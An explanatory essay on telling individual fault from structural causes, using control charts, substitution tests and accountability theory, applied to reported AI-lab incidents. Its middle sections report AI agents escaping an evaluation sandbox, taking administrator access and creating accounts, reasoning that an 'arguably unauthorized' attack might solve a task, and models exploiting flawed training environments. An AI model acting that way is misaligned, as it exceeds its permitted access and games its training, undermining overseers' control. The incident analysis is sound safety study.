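To run the substitution test with real people, the company can give six experienced reviewers the information the person had and ask each privately what they would do. The reviewers shouldn't be told what happened next, because people who know that a warning came before a disaster find it hard to imagine missing it. The exercise should also include the time limit and some of the person's other work, since a calm reviewer with an hour to spare is a poor substitute for someone who had five minutes at night.

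The test fails if all the substitutes have the same bad training, although in that case the training is itself a structural cause. Both kinds of cause can also be present, as when a careless reviewer has a workload that would be too high for anyone. The company then has two problems to fix, and finding one does not rule out the other.

To check the effect of workload, an investigator needs records from before the failure. If reviewers wrongly dismiss 4 per cent of alerts on days with 10 alerts and 12 per cent on days with 40, overload is a plausible cause. But alerts may also be harder on busy days, so the comparison should use alerts of similar difficulty.

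### Separating a bad reviewer from bad luck

When managers rank reviewers, somebody always comes last, even if all of them are equally good. A control chart, which the physicist Walter Shewhart invented in the 1920s for factory work, helps to tell ordinary variation from a difference that needs explaining. For a rate such as the share of reviews that finish late, the usual limits are:

limits = p ± 3 × √[p(1 − p)/n]

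Here p is the average rate for the whole team and n is the number of reviews per person. Suppose each reviewer completes 50 reviews and 20 per cent are late on average. The square root is 0.057, so the limits are about 3 and 37 per cent. A reviewer with 17 late reviews (34 per cent) is within those limits, so the chart provides no evidence of a personal fault.

A reviewer whose true rate of late reviews is 20 per cent has only about a 1.4 per cent chance of 17 or more late reviews. But if a manager looks for the worst record in a team of 20 equally good reviewers, there is about a 25 per cent chance that at least one will do that badly.

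The American statistician W. Edwards Deming used to demonstrate this with a box of beads, a fifth of them red. Volunteers scooped up 50 at a time with a paddle. Deming, acting as their manager, praised those who drew few red beads and scolded those who drew many, although none could control the result. The only way to get fewer red beads was to change what was in the box. Likewise, if every reviewer is within the limits but having 20 per cent of reviews late is unacceptable, the company has to change the work.

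With small samples, the chart can miss a real difference. The table's last column gives the chance of detecting a reviewer whose true rate is 40 per cent, twice the average.

| Reviews per person | Upper limit | Chance of exceeding it if the true rate is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58% | 17% |
| 20 | 47% | 24% |
| 50 | 37% | 66% |
| 200 | 28% | over 99% |

After only ten reviews, a result within the chart's limits is weak evidence that the reviewer is not at fault. The chart suits frequent work, such as judging alerts or flagged training environments, but major release decisions are too rare for it to be useful.

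The formula also assumes that reviews are equally difficult and independent. A specialist who gets the hardest cases may exceed the limit while working better than anyone else, and one late checkpoint can delay ten reviews at once. A result outside the limits is a reason to check what is different about the reviewer or their work. The difference may have nothing to do with ability.

### When the individual is an AI agent

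Investigators of recent incidents also have to explain the behaviour of AI agents, and they can easily blame the model as they would blame a person. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapted methods from accident investigation to avoid this. They sort causes into three groups:

- system factors, such as training data, learning methods and the standing instructions a developer gives a model;
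- contextual factors, such as the task, the available tools and the information an agent receives;
- cognitive errors, in which an agent fails to notice something, misunderstands it, chooses badly or carries out a plan incorrectly.

Cognitive errors are closest to the harm, but they arise from the other two. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive error" to describe observable behaviour, without implying a human-like mind.

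Contextual factors, system factors and cognitive errors all contributed to the Hugging Face attack. One contextual factor was that the evaluation's 898 tasks included 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved. Some of these may have been impossible, and the 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Training was a system factor, since it had sometimes rewarded models for probing and exploiting their surroundings. One cognitive error was an agent's reasoning, quoted in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and risky, but might lead to the solution.

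An investigator can run the substitution test many times on a model. OpenAI found that models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during this evaluation could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. This is strong evidence that the setting mattered. The model also mattered, because an internal research model did most of the damage and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part in the same evaluation.

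Anthropic is using a similar method on its own July incidents, rerunning the models with specific changes to the test environment. One of its fictional targets had the same name as a real website, which made it harder to tell what was part of the exercise. If the models stay within bounds when the target has a different name, the original name was an important cause.

The framework covers agents, not the staff who supervise them. For people, Ezell and colleagues point to a four-level classification system from aviation that covers unsafe acts, the conditions that made them more likely, unsafe supervision and the influence of the wider organisation. An investigator who stops at the first level has not explained why the mistake happened.

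### OpenAI's decision of 27 June

The on-call decision not to stop OpenAI's evaluation on a Saturday in June can only be judged from records, because nobody can rerun that day with different staff. The alert was for a port sweep, which tries many network connections to find open ones, and responders found agents using the package system to reach other parts of the network. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, wrote that on-call staff "determined" that the evaluation could continue, whereas OpenAI wrote only that they "advised" it. The difference matters because a retelling can make someone who gave advice appear to have made the decision.

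Recurrence is the best evidence of a structural cause. An internal team had seen similar behaviour a month before, and the evaluations resumed soon after the outage in early July. The same people may have taken part more than once, but three responses in six weeks failed to address why agents kept getting out, which is hard to attribute to one person's mistake.

It is less clear what a competent substitute would have done. Agents had obtained administrator access to the package system and created two administrator accounts on the evening before the alert. OpenAI reports finding evidence of this only on 5 July. A careful responder might have found the signs on 27 June and stopped the run if they were easy to see, but nobody on call could have done so if OpenAI's monitoring did not cover them. The company has since added sensors to individual machines, which suggests, but does not prove, that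 its responders had too little visibility.

Their authority and tools are equally uncertain. OpenAI's later work on shutdown software and decision rights suggests that runs had been hard to stop or that the rules had been unclear. But companies often improve a procedure after an accident even if the old one was adequate, so this work is weaker evidence than a record from June would be.

To settle the matter, an investigator would need to know:

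- what the alert and the available logs showed, and how long the responders examined them;
- what their written instructions required, and whether they could stop the run themselves;
- how many other alerts they had to handle that day;
- whom they informed, and what those people replied;
- how other responders had dealt with similar alerts.

The outside review could not show why people let the evaluation continue, though outsiders can read what some agents wrote as they joined the attack. The review covered 26 June to 13 July (METR, 2026), longer than the week that press coverage had mentioned. That period includes the decision to continue, but OpenAI's investigation process and planned repairs were out of scope.

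A later incident offers a rough comparison. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in September OpenAI's new monitoring system flagged a model's internet access within 15 minutes, and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The faster response fits a structural explanation, because the company had changed its monitoring and its rules. But everyone was also far more alert after July, and the September incident happened in a training run and involved a different fault.

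Based on the published evidence, the decision seems to have resulted more from missing rules and information than from one person's incompetence. It would be unfair to discipline the responders on that evidence, but also premature to clear them, because OpenAI has not published the facts that could show carelessness.

### Anthropic's dismissed flags

Anthropic's reviewers made a different mistake by dismissing some correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms. The company refers to "reviewers" in the plural, which is slight evidence of a shared cause, but the plural could also mean two careless people in a team of 20.

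Anthropic is well placed to investigate further because this work is frequent and recorded. A second person could judge a random sample of each reviewer's dismissals without seeing who made them. Suppose the company checks 100 dismissals per reviewer and finds that 8 per cent were wrong on average. The upper control limit is then about 16 per cent. If every reviewer's error rate is between 4 and 13 per cent, the company should look at the criteria and the quality of the flags. If one reviewer's rate is 22 per cent, it should find out whether that person had harder cases, less time or poor judgement.

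The dates of the wrong dismissals would help test for overload. If wrong dismissals rose while the backlog grew in the spring and fell after the April freeze, workload probably contributed. If they stayed level, unclear criteria are a more likely cause.

The most important missing facts are how many flags were wrongly dismissed, how many reviewers dismissed them, and how many flags each reviewer had to judge per day. It also matters whether reviewers could see the model exploiting the environment or only a short warning, and whether they could ask the environment's owner for an explanation. The owner knows the environment best but may want to keep it in training.

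Anthropic has chosen structural remedies, but its stricter criteria for dismissing flags could make the problem worse if overload is part of the cause. A reviewer who needs 12 minutes per flag instead of 10 has a fifth more work, which can make the queue much longer when reviewers are already near capacity. More precise flags would offset this by leaving reviewers fewer to judge.

### When blame is fair

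One objection to structural explanations is that they can excuse everyone. A reviewer can blame the workload, a manager the budget and an executive the competition. If an organisation accepts every such excuse, nobody has much reason to behave better. This resembles what Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible.

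In *Balancing "No Blame" with Accountability in Patient Safety* (2009), Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost, doctors and leading advocates of patient safety, supported the system approach for most errors but argued that hospitals had become too reluctant to punish people who ignored proven rules. Their main example was hand hygiene. Many hospitals had trained their staff and put disinfectant within easy reach, but clinicians still often failed to clean their hands.

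For persistent offenders they proposed penalties, such as a week's suspension from treating patients, but only if the problem is serious and there is good evidence that the practice prevents harm. Staff must also know the rule, and the hospital must have removed the obstacles to following it and must monitor compliance fairly. These conditions resemble the questions about information, time and authority. Once an organisation has met them, someone who still breaks the rule has little reason to blame the system.

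A lab could meet these conditions for some tasks. Suppose engineers must verify that a test environment is closed off before each evaluation. The check takes ten minutes with a tool that works, and everyone has practised it. Over 40 evaluations each, most engineers skip the check once, but one skips it 12 times and records it as done. The false records make this misconduct, even if the engineer was busy. The conditions are much harder to meet for judgements about ambiguous test results, because experts disagree about which judgement is correct.

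Companies can also misuse a claim of individual misconduct, so the accused need a fair way to answer it. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety and alignment, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI said the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. The three called this a pretext for punishing people who were outspoken about safety or worked with outside researchers. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property and invited it to send him its specific concerns.

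A useful variant of the substitution test here is whether OpenAI would have dismissed another employee for sharing the same information with an outsider it liked better. Two of the three had helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak's job included dealing with the outside investigators, so the boundary between authorised and unauthorised sharing matters especially. An independent investigator would need to know the rule, what the three shared, what permission they had and how OpenAI treated similar cases. Without those facts, outsiders cannot tell whether they were dismissed for misconduct or in retaliation. The three also warned, KJZZ reports, that their dismissal had a chilling effect on former colleagues, and that could be a structural harm even if OpenAI was right about the breach.

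### Responsibility for the structure

Somebody chose the workloads, budgets and rules that reviewers work under, or had the power to change them and did not. A structural explanation of a reviewer's mistake can therefore be the first step towards holding an executive responsible.

David Robinson, a safety transparency lead at OpenAI, blamed the company's culture when he left in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* summarises his argument that OpenAI fixed problems only after they emerged, which he thought effectively guaranteed failures. He wanted labs to learn from fields such as aviation and nuclear engineering. His years inside the company make his account more credible, but "culture" is too broad to test or to hold anyone responsible for. A claim that executives approved evaluations without live monitoring would be more useful,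 because an investigator could check who approved them and what they knew.

The same four questions apply to leaders. The two employees whose warnings about monitoring were set aside to keep the launch schedule told the New York Times that no further security measures followed, DT Next reports. If their account is right, the executives they warned had the information and authority that the on-call staff may have lacked. The executives also had more time, since they were warned months before the attack.

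A cause is more likely to be structural if other competent executives would have done the same. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped tests and attacked outside systems, which suggests that some causes are common to the industry. These could include competition, poor tools for isolating models or a shared failure to foresee what agents would do. But OpenAI has disclosed the largest known number of incidents, although a company that monitors more will also find more. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs a research non-profit, told the Times that the problem was in some sense specific to OpenAI, though he thought other companies were not much better.

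Competition may explain why executives refused to delay tests, but it is a weaker excuse than a reviewer's overloaded shift, because an executive can move a launch date, hire staff, ask the board for more money or tell regulators that the industry needs a common rule. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young argued in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) that people who contribute to a harmful structure share responsibility for changing it, even if they are not to blame for it, and that those with more power over the structure bear more of this responsibility. She was writing about injustices such as sweatshop labour, but her reasoning also applies to a company.

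It is fair to blame a leader for a structural failure if they knew or should have known about the danger, could reasonably have reduced it, and did not try. Having the power to change the structure is not enough on its own. A first accident under a rule that everyone considered adequate may meet none of these conditions, but after a second accident of the same kind, it is much harder for a leader to claim ignorance. Structural explanations therefore don't excuse everyone, because a person who receives a report of a structural problem can no longer say they didn't know about it.

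A company can apply this distinction by sending each structural finding to a named executive with the authority to fix it, and by recording the reply and a deadline. Suppose an investigator reports in March that night responders cannot stop an evaluation. The executive promises a fix by May, nothing changes, and in June a responder watches a dangerous run continue. The responder should not lose their job over it, but the executive has to explain the delay. If the executive asked the board for the money in April and the board refused, the board has to explain instead.
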